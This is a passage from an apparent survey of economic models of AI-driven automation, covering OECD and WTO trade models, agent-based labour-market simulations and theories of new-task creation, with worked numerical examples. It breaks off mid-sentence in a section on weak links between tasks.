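Trade lets countries benefit from AI used abroad. In the OECD model, foreign productivity gains account for up to half of the total benefit in Latin American and Central and Eastern European members, though that total is small. Filippucci and colleagues also ran the model once for each country, assuming it used no AI while all the others did. That country's imports became cheaper, but so did the foreign products competing with its exports, and it gained little overall. Countries that sell knowledge-intensive services lost the most competitiveness.

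Importing from countries that use a lot of AI might also teach firms how to use it. When Filippucci and colleagues add a strong version of this effect, the productivity gain triples in some Latin American countries. They acknowledge that the effect they assume is substantially larger than earlier research on innovation has found.

In the WTO's scenario where poorer countries don't catch up, GDP rises by 13.7 percent in high-income countries and 7.6 percent in low-income ones. Better digital infrastructure in poorer countries changes these figures to 12.2 and 11.0 percent. If poorer countries also become as productive as the leaders at tasks done with AI, their gain reaches 15.3 percent, and becoming better at producing AI adds almost nothing to it.

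The WTO gives two reasons for this last result: countries can import AI services, and the AI industry is a small part of the economy. The first is plausible as long as suppliers are willing and allowed to sell. The second follows from the growth rate the modellers assume for the industry. In *Through the looking glass*, the working paper behind the simulations, Bekkers, Humphreys and colleagues (2025) report that the effects on income distribution depend on AI's long-run growth rate.

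### Jobs and the supply of capital

Filippucci and colleagues hold the share of people in work constant, which they justify by their ten-year horizon. Workers can move between industries within a country, but capital cannot move. An earlier OECD study by Filippucci, Gal and Schief compared the two extremes, in which workers and capital can both move or neither can. The newer model also has no saving decision. To allow for investment, Filippucci and colleagues multiply the income gains by 1.5 after solving the model.

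Employment can change in the WTO model, and it rises by 3 to 4 percent for low-skilled workers and 1 to 2 percent for everyone else. Real wages rise for all groups, but the gap between high-skilled and low-skilled pay narrows by 3 to 4 percent. This is because AI takes over 7 to 9 percent of the tasks done by medium-skilled and high-skilled workers, but only about 3 percent of those done by low-skilled workers. The cost of capital rises by about 14 percent relative to wages, because the AI industry needs a lot of capital and households save a fixed share of their income.

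A much smaller model shows how strongly such results depend on the supply of capital. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, published in November 2026, divides the European Union's economy into public services, such as schools and hospitals, and a market sector for everything else. The number of workers is fixed, and all have jobs. Firms can rent as much capital as they like at a world price. In the main scenario, capital's share of tasks rises from 54 to 59 percent in the market sector and from 22 to 25 percent in public services. Doing a task with capital initially costs 20 percent less than doing it with labour.

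Automating another 5 percent of market tasks at a 20 percent saving (22.3 log points) cuts unit cost by 0.05 × 22.3, or 1.1 log points. Competition stops firms from keeping the saving, and the price of capital is fixed, so the wage rises until the saving is used up. Labour makes up 41 percent of market costs after the change, so the wage rises by 1.1 / 0.41, or about 2.8 percent. Output rises much more, by 12 percent, because firms rent a lot of extra capital.

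In this scenario, the government deficit widens despite faster growth if public services grow in line with demand. Labour income is taxed at 37 percent and capital income at just under 20 percent, a gap of 17.4 percentage points. The labour share falls by about 4.5 percentage points, which lowers revenue by 4.5 × 0.174, or nearly 0.8 percent of value added. The rising relative cost of public services (Baumol's cost disease) adds a little more, so the deficit widens by 0.87 percent of value added. The increase ranges from 0.41 percent in Luxembourg to 1.43 percent in Slovakia, mostly because the gap between labour and capital taxes differs. If governments instead freeze the quantity of public services while the economy grows, the deficit shrinks by 1.54 percent.

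The wage result reverses when the amount of capital is fixed. Firms then compete for the same machines, the rental rate rises from 15.8 percent to about 17 percent, and the saving from automating a task shrinks from 20 percent to 3 or 4 percent. Displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks, and the wage falls by 9 to 10 percent. With twice as much automation in the market sector, the equations have no solution in which machines remain cheaper than people at the tasks that machines can do.

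The paper assumes that capital is fixed in the short run and available at the world rental rate in the long run. The long-run assumption is reasonable for one small country, which can rent machines from abroad. It is harder to defend when every country automates at once, because the world as a whole can't import capital. How quickly the rental rate comes back down then depends on how fast people can build chips and data centres. The paper acknowledges that a shock common to many economies could raise the world rental rate.

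Ownership of the new capital also matters. If foreigners own all of it and pay tax in their own countries, the EU deficit widens by 2.9 percent of value added, even with public services frozen. The OECD model leaves out this flow of income abroad. Nobody in it produces AI, so European or Mexican firms get the productivity gain without paying an American supplier. Filippucci and colleagues argue that this omission is acceptable as long as competition among AI companies keeps prices low.

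### When the change is large

These models are most reliable for modest changes, such as a new tariff, partly because of their elasticities. As in the ten-task economy, a mistake about σ hardly matters when the productivity gain is small. But after a hundredfold gain in one sector of the closed two-sector economy, output is 3.3 times its old level if σ is 0.5 and 50.5 times if σ is 2. Caliendo and Parro's estimates describe how buyers reacted to tariff changes, so they are weak evidence about what people would do if legal advice became a hundred times cheaper. The models also keep σ constant however far prices move.

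The input–output table has a similar weakness. In a CES function, a product with a zero share in the starting year keeps a zero share however cheap it becomes. A country that exported no AI services in 2019 will therefore never export any in the model unless the modeller adds them by hand, as the WTO did when it created an AI industry. In the OECD model, AI saves only labour and capital, although firms could also use it to waste less material or do without some of their suppliers.

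The assumption of full employment becomes less plausible as automation increases. Workers who lose a few percent of their tasks can probably find others within ten years. With much more automation, the next round may arrive before workers have moved to new tasks, but a model that assumes full employment would still show every worker in a job. The WTO found that if the AI industry grew beyond what the four scenarios assume, employment and real wages would fall for medium-skilled and high-skilled workers.

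The productivity assumption is the hardest of these to fix. Filippucci and colleagues, like Acemoglu, measure exposure once, from what language models and software built on them could do in 2023, and hold it fixed for a decade. In their model, higher profits from AI don't lead anyone to develop better AI. In the WTO's model, the AI industry attracts capital and buys more electronics as it expands, but the modellers still set its growth rate. If AI made up a large share of the economy, that growth rate would largely determine the GDP forecast, and the WTO would need to recalculate its finding that poorer countries gain little from producing their own AI.

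## Agent-based models of automation

Someone who loses a job to AI may search for another for months, and will probably spend less in the meantime. A general equilibrium model with full employment leaves out both effects. Economists who want to include them often build an agent-based model, in which a computer keeps a record for each worker and firm and updates it according to rules.

The modeller writes the rules, sets the starting values and runs the program forward a week or a month at a time. Markets need not clear, so a simulated month can end with unsold goods, unfilled vacancies and people out of work. The program calculates the unemployment rate by counting the simulated people who have no job. Many details, such as which applicant gets a vacancy, are random, so modellers run the program many times and average the results.

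### From one firm's software to another firm's sales

Bertani, Raberto and Teglio (2020), in *The productivity and unemployment effects of the digital transformation*, use Eurace, a large agent-based model with households, firms, banks, a government and a central bank. In simplified form, a month in it goes like this:

1. A firm that makes consumer goods gets better software. It bases its sales forecast on past sales and can now make that amount with fewer people, so it fires the rest.
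2. If it needs money, it uses its profits first, then asks a bank for a loan, and issues shares last. The bank charges riskier borrowers more.
3. The fired workers collect unemployment benefit and look for work. Firms that can't fill their vacancies raise their wage offer and try once more.
4. Each household sets a budget based on its income and savings. It is more likely to buy the cheaper products.
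5. Firms that sold less than before lower their forecasts, and some of them fire people too.

Suppose a furniture maker fires ten people who each earned $800 a week and spent all of it. They now each get $400 a week in benefits and spend all of that, so shops lose $4,000 in weekly sales. If shops need one worker for every $1,000 of weekly sales, they fire four people. Those four also each spend $400 a week less, which eliminates another 1.6 jobs, and so on. These further losses add up to 4/(1 − 0.4), or about 6.7 jobs on top of the first ten.

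This sum assumes that nobody spends the money the furniture maker saved. But if the furniture maker cuts its prices, its customers have more left to spend in the shops, and if it pays a software company, that company may hire people. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models the same loop with equations rather than a simulation. In its model, spending on an industry's products falls in proportion to the share of tasks its firms automate, because money moves from workers to owners, who spend less of it on those products. A simulation can include the prices, loans and new jobs that weaken or strengthen the loop.

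### When productivity outruns sales

In Eurace, software companies spend most of their revenue on human researchers. The chance that a company finishes a better version in a given month is

$$p = 1 - \frac{1}{1 + \eta M}$$

where M is the number of person-months of research since the last version and η is a number that the modeller chooses. After ten person-months, the chance is 33 percent if η is 0.05 and 83 percent if η is 0.5. Each new version raises the productivity of the firms that use it by a fixed percentage.

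Bertani and colleagues ran the model twenty times for each value of η. The table gives averages over twenty simulated years.

| Research speed (η) | Productivity | Unemployment | Real wage | Real consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no software research | 1.0 | 2.8% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.05 | 1.6 | 1.8% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 4.3% | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.2 | 3.8 | 15.8% | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 0.3 | 5.0 | 25.2% | 1.6 | 1.8 |
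| 0.5 | 6.8 | 35.2% | 1.5 | 1.7 |

At the slowest speed, unemployment is lower than with no research, because software companies hire more people than other firms let go. At higher speeds, their hiring can't keep up with the layoffs. Prices fall and people buy more, but sales grow much more slowly than productivity, so firms need fewer and fewer workers.

Raising η from 0.2 to 0.5 increases productivity by almost 80 percent but reduces consumption. So many people lose their wages that firms sell less, own fewer machines and buy fewer software licences, which leaves software companies with less money for research. After twenty years, productivity is higher with η at 0.4 than at 0.5.

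The 35 percent figure is a poor guide to what AI would do. The model has only one consumer good, so people who can afford more can only buy more of the same thing, and no new industry can hire those who lose their jobs. Bertani and colleagues acknowledge that having only one good and assuming exponential productivity growth partly explain the unemployment. Software in the model also raises the productivity of labour and machines equally. No task moves from a worker to a machine, so the model tests the effect of fast productivity growth more than the effect of automation.

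Another family of models, which Dosi and Roventini (2025) call "Schumpeter meeting Keynes" in *Agent-Based Macroeconomics*, also combines innovation inside the model with demand that can fall short. In *Technological paradigms, labour creation and destruction in a multi-sector agent-based model*, Dosi, Pereira and colleagues (2021) let new industries appear as the simulation runs, and study when these industries create enough jobs to make up for those that technology destroys.

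### Which jobs people can move to

People in Eurace differ in education but can take most of the jobs in it. Real workers have fewer options. Del Rio-Chanona, Mealy and colleagues (2021), in *Occupational mobility and automation*, built a network of 464 American occupations, using data on the job changes people made between 2010 and 2017. In each period some workers lose their jobs, some vacancies open, and every unemployed person sends one application. The probability that someone from occupation i applies to occupation j is

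$$q_{ij} = \frac{v_j A_{ij}}{\sum_l v_l A_{il}}$$

where v_j is the number of vacancies in j and A_ij is the past probability of moving from i to j. Say that 60 percent of typists who change jobs find another typing job and 10 percent become receptionists. If there are 10 vacancies for typists and 60 for receptionists, an unemployed typist is equally likely to apply for either kind. Each vacancy then goes to one of its applicants at random, and some get no applicants.

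In the model by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, automation changes how many workers each occupation needs over thirty years, with most of the change happening within about ten. They base the size of the change on Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's estimates of the probability that computers could do each occupation. They treat a probability of 0.72 as if 72 percent of the occupation's jobs disappeared, which they admit is a simplification. They also assume that working hours fall in the remaining jobs, so that the total number of jobs stays the same.

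In the model, unemployment rises from 5.3 percent to a peak of 6.7 percent and then falls again. If everyone could move to any occupation equally easily, it would rise only from 4.1 to 4.7 percent. Dispatchers and pharmacy aides both have an automation probability of about 0.72, but long-term unemployment rises by 21 percent among dispatchers and falls by 17 percent among pharmacy aides, who can move more easily into growing occupations. It also rises among childcare workers, whose automation probability is below 0.2, because people from automated occupations compete for their jobs. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the research, similarly notes that AI exposure ratings cover one job at a time and ignore where its workers could go next.

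With a different set of ratings, from Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, total unemployment hardly changes, because those ratings spread automation more evenly and fewer people have to change occupation. The modellers have fixed the total number of jobs, so the model would show almost no rise in unemployment if AI took over a similar share of every occupation. This is a serious limitation for studying very capable AI. When the modellers let that total fall, more workers lose their jobs in every occupation.

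The speed of adoption matters as well. In *Too fast to adjust* (2026), which is not agent-based, adoption follows an S-shaped curve and the number of workers displaced per year peaks at

$$\frac{\bar{\imath}\,\kappa}{4}$$

where ī is the share of work that machines eventually take over and κ is the speed of adoption. Doubling the speed doubles the peak, although the total number of displaced workers stays the same. If retraining programmes can take only so many people a year, a faster transition leaves more of them waiting.

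### AI systems that apply for jobs

In *Displacement Is Endogenous*, Fofanah (2026) simulates a market where AI systems apply for jobs alongside 300 people. The 25 firms hire the cheapest applicant who is good enough. They also replace an employee with an AI system if the saving over twelve periods exceeds the cost of firing. When AI costs 70 percent of a human wage, unemployment rises by 4.1 percentage points. If firms can't change their number of positions, it rises by 23.7 points.

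The change in unemployment depends on how much more firms sell when they cut prices. If a 1 percent price cut raises sales by 1.5 percent, unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points. If it raises sales by 8 percent, unemployment barely changes, because firms create enough positions for both people and AI.

Fofanah also finds that AI does more damage when it costs as much as a person. Unemployment then rises by 9.2 percentage points, even though nobody is fired. Firms have little reason to expand, and AI systems still fill many of the vacancies because they see every advert at once, while people find vacancies slowly. This result depends on assuming an unlimited supply of AI applicants. The model also holds wages fixed and leaves out the fall in demand when people lose their pay. About 32 percent of people are unemployed after AI arrives, and Fofanah presents the results as showing a mechanism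 rather than describing a real market.

### Language models as the simulated people

In all of these models, the modeller has to specify in advance how people will react. *AgentEconomist* (2026) argues that language models can give plausible responses to new events, such as AI regulation or a universal basic income, that are hard to capture in fixed rules. *Position* (2026), a paper on predicting AI's effect on work, describes a language-model simulation by Ayush Chopra and colleagues that covers 8.4 million simulated New Yorkers. It also warns that the simulated behaviour may reflect the language model's biases rather than how the population behaves.

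Two experiments suggest that this is a serious problem. In *Is AI Widening the Wage Gap?*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,000 Chinese workers over five years. Each year a language model determined whether each employed worker would learn new skills, change occupation, stay put or stop working. Fixed rules set the effect on pay, such as a 21 percent rise for successfully learning new skills. The ratio of average pay in the top tenth to that in the bottom tenth rose from 5.3 to 7.7.

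With three other language models, the final ratio was between 8.8 and 9.8. Hu and colleagues emphasise that inequality rose every time. But in a separate set of thirty runs, the ratio averaged 7.3 with AI and 6.4 without it, so the choice of language model affected the ratio more than AI did. When workers chose at random, AI made almost no difference. The instructions also include suggested reactions for the workers. A worker with medium exposure to AI reads, "You're worried but not yet panicking."

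*But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) simulates a town in Nepal where 100 language-model agents work, shop and run businesses. Businesses earned 4.6 times as much in the runs with the most tourists as in the runs with the fewest, but wages hardly differed, and the agents changed only 0.3 percent of menu prices. Twenty agents who received a cash gift spent 3 to 4 percent of it in almost two weeks, whereas human households typically spend 20 to 50 percent of a windfall.

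Agents that react so little to money are a poor choice for simulating what happens when people lose their wages, even if two weeks is a short time to spend a windfall. Replacing the language model changed every outcome that Regmi and colleagues measured, but deleting the agents' memories had no detectable effect.

### What stays fixed

These models drop different parts of the equilibrium approach.

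| | Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues | Bertani and colleagues | Fofanah | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a new job takes time | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Lost wages reduce firms' sales | no | yes | no | no |
| Wages respond to the labour market | no | yes | no | no |
| New products or occupations appear | no | no | no | no |
| AI does research | no | no | no | no |

None of the four models assumes perfect foresight, where people correctly predict the future and plan for it. Firms in Eurace look at past sales. Workers in the network model look at current vacancies, so they may move into an occupation that is about to shrink.

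An agent-based model can also keep the assumption that firms sell everything they can make. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) does this in a model of how governments could tax the profits from AI. Households differ in wealth and move money abroad to avoid tax, but weak demand never limits output.

Modellers usually decide the path of technology in advance too. Bertani and colleagues come closest to explaining that path, since research in their model depends on software companies' revenue, but people do all the research and the modellers choose η. The practice extends beyond AI. For *Agent-based macroeconomics for the UK's Seventh Carbon Budget* (2026), researchers at Oxford working with a British government department first made their model follow official projections of green technology and left their own projections for a later stage.

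### Too many parameters, and rules from ordinary times

Economists often object that agent-based models have so many adjustable numbers that a modeller can make even a wrong model fit past data. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues chose several of these numbers in their model to reproduce the US Beveridge curve for 2008 to 2018, which shows the tendency for unemployment to be low when vacancies are plentiful. They acknowledge they may have fitted the curve too closely. When they set the rates of job loss and new vacancies by another method, the exact unemployment figures changed, but the overall pattern across occupations remained.

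Lopes Alves, Dyer and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network-Based Parameter Estimation of a Labour Market Agent-Based Model*, offer a more systematic way to choose such numbers. They ran the network model many times with different settings and trained a neural network to estimate the settings from the results. It recovered the rates of job loss and new vacancies and the probability of staying in the same occupation. But the test data came from the network model itself, because no real data exist for the thirty-year automation shock it simulates. The test therefore shows only that the method can find the right settings if the model is correct.

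Wossnig varies many parameters at once and measures how much each one affects the results. In his model, wealth inequality depends mainly on how much investment returns differ between households, and less on how people respond to taxes, which is harder to estimate. He cautions that his estimates of the effect of those responses are imprecise.

Varying a model's parameters does not test its agents' rules of behaviour, which a large change could make obsolete. A firm can forecast reasonably well from past sales in an ordinary year, but probably could not if a third of its customers lost their jobs. Similarly, the job changes people made between 2010 and 2017 are a poor guide to where they would go if most office work disappeared. *Economic World Model* (2026), which uses AI methods to learn its agents' behaviour, also had more difficulty with shocks. Its simulated distribution of household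 consumption overlapped with the real one by 94.9 percent, but sudden turning points, such as the one in 2020, were harder to predict.

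## Whether the list of tasks is fixed, and who does the new ones

Most economic models of automation use a list of tasks that somebody drew up before AI arrived. But people keep inventing new kinds of work, so a modeller who fixes the list needs a reason, and a modeller who lets it grow has to decide who does the additions. There are three common assumptions:

- The list never changes, so every task that machines take over leaves one fewer for people.
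- The list grows, and people do the new tasks.
- The list grows, and each new task goes to whoever can do it more cheaply, a person or a machine.

People can easily confuse whether new tasks will appear with who will do them. The fact that new jobs have always appeared is a good reason to reject a fixed list of tasks, but it is no reason to think that people will get the next ones.

### Displacement and reinstatement

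Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo built the best-known model in which new tasks join the list. They call the loss of tasks to machines the displacement effect, and the arrival of new tasks for people the reinstatement effect. The model's tasks lie on a line from N − 1 to N, with the oldest at the bottom. Machines do everything below a point I and people do the rest, so people's share of the tasks is N − I. Automation raises I. Inventing new work raises N, which adds tasks at the top of the line and drops the same number from the bottom.

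Suppose machines take over three tasks in the ten-task economy, at the same cost per unit as people. This displacement cuts the labour share from 100 to 70 percent. If a new task for people then replaces one of those three, the labour share recovers to 80 percent. The reinstatement ratio (ρ), the number of new tasks for people per automated task, is one-third here. At a ratio of 1, people would have as many tasks as before.

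In *The Race Between Machine and Man*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2016) show how an economy could keep automation and the creation of new tasks in balance. Automation makes it cheaper to produce things with labour, which discourages further automation and encourages firms to create new tasks for people. But if renting machines is cheap enough relative to wages in the long run, machines end up doing every task. The model therefore does not guarantee that new work will replace the old, and very capable AI could make machines that cheap.

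### Eight decades of new job titles

The best evidence on new work comes from job titles. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) collected new titles from eight decades and linked them to American census records. They also used patents to measure how much inventions helped workers in each occupation and how much they automated their work. They found that most people now work in job specialties introduced since 1940.

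New work emerged in occupations where inventions complemented what the occupation produced or where demand rose, and automation slowed its emergence. Over the past four decades, automation has reduced demand for labour more strongly than before, while augmentation has not become better at raising it.

*What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, traces the higher pay in new work to new kinds of expertise that few people have yet. According to a summary from MIT, 18 percent of American workers between 2011 and 2023 had jobs introduced since 1970. That share is much lower than the majority found in the earlier study, at least partly because the count starts thirty years later.

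These studies suggest that the list of tasks was not fixed in the past, at least at the level of job titles. They are weaker evidence about who will do new work in future. For most of those eighty years, no machine could learn a new office job soon after it appeared, so people got the work partly by default. The link between pay and scarce expertise is another reason for caution, because if an AI system could acquire the same expertise, its owner could run as many copies as customers wanted, and the expertise would no longer be scarce.

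### How many new tasks per automated task

Korinek and colleagues let the list of tasks grow and assign the new ones to people. Their modest scenario uses a ratio of 0.5 new tasks for each automated one. This ratio comes from a 2019 study by Acemoglu and Restrepo, who estimated that new tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones between 1947 and 1987, but were about half as numerous between 1987 and 2017. The lower ratios in the substantial and extreme scenarios, 0.25 and 0, are assumptions about AI.

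The ratio has a large effect on the results. The table below keeps every other input of the extreme scenario for 2030 and solves the model's full-employment equations with three different ratios. (The published results include unemployment, so they differ a little in the first row for the labour share and rather more for GDP.)

| New tasks per automated task | Labour share (60% without AI) | Average wage, relative to no AI | GDP, relative to no AI |
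|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | +7% | +43% |
| 0.5 | 55% | +16% | +26% |
| 1 | 66% | +22% | +11% |

With one new task for every two automated, the labour share falls by 5 percentage points instead of 15. With one new task for every one automated, it rises, because people have as many tasks as before and buyers spend a smaller share of their money on the automated tasks, which have become cheap. GDP grows less when there are more new tasks per automated task, mainly because firms need fewer extra machines if people do more of the work.

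The ratio ρ counts only the new tasks that people do, so a value of zero could describe an economy where nobody invents new tasks or one where people invent thousands and AI does them all. The historical estimate has the same limitation. It comes from decades when machines could not do most new work, so it is a poor guide to a period when they may be able to.

### New procedures for old tasks

Jones and Tonetti keep the list fixed and defend the choice. They accept that "repair the computer" and "enter data into a spreadsheet" did not always exist as tasks, but they define each task broadly enough that people have always done it, and treat innovation as the invention of new procedures. For example, farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and a plough, and now with a tractor that steers by GPS.

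Firms use whichever procedure is cheapest, so in the equations a new procedure is the same as a rise in the productivity of labour or capital at an old task, which keeps the model simple. Jones and Tonetti also tried a version in which people invent new goods that need new tasks, but it was much more complicated and made many of the same predictions. GATE, the 2025 takeoff model by Ege Erdil and colleagues, keeps its set of tasks fixed too.

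The argument works better for output than for jobs. A new procedure could in principle return a task to people, if it made them cheaper than the machine. Jones and Tonetti rule this out by assuming that a task never goes back to people once it has been automated. In their model, the number of tasks for people can only shrink, even when a new occupation such as computer repair appears. That is a reasonable simplification in a study of growth, but it makes the model unsuitable for judging whether people will run out of tasks.

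### What an eleventh task does

Another reason Jones and Tonetti avoid new tasks is that an extra task can lower output. If the ten-task economy gains an eleventh task and all eleven are equally important, each has a weight of 1/11 in the formula. Ten workers spread evenly over eleven tasks produce 10/11 of a unit of each, so output falls from 1 to 0.91.

That fall would happen at any elasticity of substitution, because the formula now averages over more tasks. Complementarity makes a difference if the existing tasks keep their weights of a tenth and the new task also gets a tenth. Output then falls to 0.83 if σ is 0.5, because production cannot do without the new task. If σ is 2, output rises to 1.10, because buyers gain from the extra variety.

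If the eleven weights are equal again and AI does some of the work for free, all ten workers can move to the work that is left.

| Who does the tasks | Output |
|---|---|
| People do all ten | 1 |
| People do all eleven | 0.91 |
| AI does the first ten, and only people can do the eleventh | 110 |
| AI does all eleven | no limit |

If only people can do the eleventh task, ten workers produce ten units of it and output is 11 × 10 = 110. Workers receive all of that income, because everything else is free. If AI can also do the eleventh task, output has no limit, but workers can no longer charge for their work because AI does it for free. The assumption about who can do the new task therefore determines both total output and who receives the income.

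No sensible firm would take on an eleventh task that lowers its output. Acemoglu and Restrepo avoid this problem because new tasks in their model replace old ones, so the total number of tasks stays the same. Korinek and colleagues follow them. Each new task in their model costs the same per unit as the work people already do, so it restores some of the wage bill without creating another weak link.

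### Whether complexity has an upper limit

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) is about artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do every task people can. Like Jones and Tonetti, Korinek and Suh use a fixed list of tasks, but they divide work much more finely. Their "atomistic" tasks are close to basic functions of the brain. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling a theory, putting together a lecture, and reading students' expressions.

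At this level, they argue, new jobs only recombine old tasks. Prompt engineering, the job of writing instructions for AI models, is new, but it consists of deciding what you want, writing it down, reading the result and judging whether to try again. People did all of these things long before AI.

Job titles describe work at a level of detail somewhere between "tilling the soil" and "reading a facial expression," which is why the census records so much new work while neither of these models has any. The finer description implies worse prospects for workers, because an AI that can perform every basic function can also do any new job made up of those functions.

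Korinek and Suh model tasks as differing in complexity, which they prefer to measure by how much computation a machine needs to do them. Adding up numbers takes very little, while walking over uneven ground takes a lot. Machines can do every task below a threshold that rises exponentially at a rate the modellers choose. Wages depend on how many tasks lie above the threshold and how fast people build machines.

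The ten-task economy can show both effects. In this example, it has thirty machines, each of which produces as much as one worker at any task it can do, and σ stays at 0.5.

| Tasks that machines can do | Output | Wage (was 1) | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 3 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 94% |
| 5 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 75% |
| 7 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 36% |
| 8 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 25% |
| 10 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 25% |

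The wage rises at first because machines take over some tasks and people can concentrate on the others. It then falls, returning to its starting level when there are still two tasks that machines can't do. With fewer than four machines for each of the other eight tasks, ten workers are too many for these two. Two of the workers move to tasks that machines can do, where a worker adds no more output than a machine, and competition lowers the other workers' pay to the same level.

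In general, labour stays scarce as long as

$$\frac{K}{L} > \frac{\Phi}{1-\Phi}$$

where K is the number of machines, L the number of workers and Φ the share of tasks that machines can do. More machines postpone the fall. With ninety instead of thirty, the wage would be 3.2 times its starting level when eight tasks are automated. But once machines can do all ten, the wage is 1 however many machines there are.

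If task complexity has an upper limit, the automation threshold eventually passes it, and wages collapse however much people save. Korinek and Suh simulate full automation after twenty years and after five, based on Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 estimate of when AGI might arrive. In the twenty-year simulation, wages grow slightly and then collapse before automation is complete, while in the five-year simulation they collapse after about three years.

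If the complexity of tasks has no upper limit, some tasks always remain for people, but wages keep rising only if the stock of machines grows faster than the remaining share of tasks shrinks. With the values that Korinek and Suh chose, the stock of machines can grow by 18 percent a year in the long run, so wages stop growing for good if automation removes more than 18 percent of the remaining tasks each year. If it removes 1 percent a year, which they call business as usual, output grows by about 2 percent a year. Growth of 18 percent a year is far above anything a large economy has achieved, so the real limit on the speed of automation could be much lower.

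They also simulate a burst of automation that leaves a long tail of harder tasks. Wages collapse at first, then start growing again around the ninth year, when people have built enough machines to make labour scarce once more.

Korinek and Suh note that human brains can do only a finite amount of computation, so an upper limit on the complexity of human tasks seems more likely if complexity means computation. Any argument that people will never run out of new tasks must then depend on something other than difficulty. Korinek and Suh suggest that people may prefer to keep some work human, such as that of priests and judges, even when machines could do it. Enough of these "nostalgic jobs" would keep wages growing after AGI.

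The model probably makes the collapse too abrupt, because it assumes that machines are as productive at tasks they can only just do as at simple ones like adding up a column of figures. If more complex tasks require more computation, tasks near the threshold should cost more to automate, and people would keep doing them until computing became cheaper.

### New tasks that machines do from the start

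*Modeling Automation in Task Space* (Hodge, 2025), an undergraduate working paper, drops the assumption that people do the new tasks. It describes each task by a list of attributes, such as how routine it is, so that every task is a point in a space and similar tasks lie close together. A task is viable if its revenue covers its cost, and a new task goes to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper, as soon as it appears. The paper sets out concepts and makes no estimates.

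Suppose checking a delivery photo for damage is worth $2 to a furniture shop. Paying a person to do it costs $5, so the shop doesn't check its photos. When AI can do it for 50 cents, the shop starts checking every photo, and AI does the work from the first day.

This example illustrates a general problem with the idea that AI creates jobs by making new activities affordable. If a task is worth doing only because AI can do it cheaply, then AI will do it, since it was not worth paying a person to. New tasks for people have to come from other sources. For example, customers who save money on automated products may spend it on things that people still make more cheaply, or a new technology may need human skills that machines lack.

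Hodge assumes that the reinstatement ratio depends on wages, the cost of machines, and what people and machines each do well. Korinek and colleagues instead set the ratio in advance and keep it constant throughout a scenario. A model that calculated the ratio would be more useful for studying very capable AI, but it would need estimates of how well people and machines will do tasks that nobody has thought of yet.

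### Jobs as sequences and bundles

A list of tasks also leaves out the order in which people do them. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2025), in *The Economic Impacts of Generative AI on the Structure of Work*, model production as a sequence of steps, which firms group into tasks and then into jobs. They use the term "AI chain" for several steps in a row that AI does, with a person checking only the final result.

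Suppose an analyst collects data, cleans it and writes a summary. Collecting and writing take an hour each by hand, while cleaning takes 15 minutes. Instructing an AI system and checking its work takes 15 minutes per attempt, and the analyst tries again until the system succeeds. Each attempt succeeds 90 percent of the time for collecting and for writing, but 75 percent for cleaning.

Using the AI system for cleaning alone takes an average of 15 / 0.75 = 20 minutes of the analyst's time, so the analyst is better off doing it by hand. Using AI for the other two steps separately takes about 17 minutes each, for a total of 48 minutes including the cleaning. But if the system does all three steps in a row and the analyst checks only the summary, an attempt succeeds 0.9 × 0.75 × 0.9 = 61 percent of the time, and the whole job takes 15 / 0.61, or about 25 minutes. Automating the cleaning as part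 of this sequence saves time, even though the analyst does that step faster by hand.

This contradicts the rule that each task goes to whoever does it more cheaply, at least if the modeller compares costs one step at a time. It also means a small improvement in AI can change several steps at once. In this example, the chain becomes worthwhile when the AI's success rate at cleaning passes about 38 percent, long before it is better than the analyst at that step.

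Demirer and colleagues tested the idea with data on which tasks people use Claude for. Within an occupation, AI tends to do runs of consecutive tasks. Occupations where the tasks suited to AI are scattered use it less than others with the same exposure. When similar tasks appear in different occupations, AI is more likely to do a task if it also does the neighbouring ones. But a language model supplied the order of the tasks in each occupation, so the results depend on that order being correct.

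Regrouping steps can also create new tasks without adding any steps. For example, somebody has to check the output at the end of the chain, which may require judgement but not the ability to do the work. Demirer and colleagues assume that a person always does this checking. A better AI system might do it too, which would remove the person's last task in the sequence.

How tasks are bundled into jobs also affects pay. Korinek and colleagues describe a 2025 paper by David Autor and Neil Thompson in which the effect of automation on a job depends on which tasks it removes. The job pays better if AI takes over the tasks that need little expertise, because the remaining work requires more of it. The wage falls if AI takes over the expert tasks, because anyone can do what is left. Automating the same number of tasks can therefore raise pay in one occupation and lower it in another. Korinek and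 colleagues leave this effect out of their own model, where everyone in an office job earns the same wage.

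## How far unautomated tasks hold back output

An economy in which machines do nine-tenths of the work might produce anywhere from hardly more than today to a hundred times as much, depending largely on the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ). If σ is below 1, the tasks that people still do cap total output, however good machines become at everything else.

### Why every task is essential

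At σ = 0.5, each task enters the CES formula as 1/y, where y is the amount of that task. As y grows, 1/y approaches zero and further increases hardly raise output, but as y shrinks toward zero, 1/y grows without limit. In the ten-task economy, cutting one task to a tenth of a unit while the other nine stay at one unit lowers output by 47 percent, and cutting it to a hundredth lowers output by 91 percent. If σ were 2, losing that task entirely would lower output by only 19 percent.

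The idea of weak links draws heavily on Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring theory", named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones adds that weak links may delay the benefits of AI but speed up the harm, since someone who uses AI to hack the financial system has to break only one link.

Now suppose AI makes some of the ten tasks free and the workers move to the others. With five tasks free, each remaining task gets two workers, and output is 10 / (5 × ½) = 4 times its old level. With nine free, all ten workers do the last task and output is 100 times its old level. In general, if a share β of the tasks becomes free, output rises by a factor of

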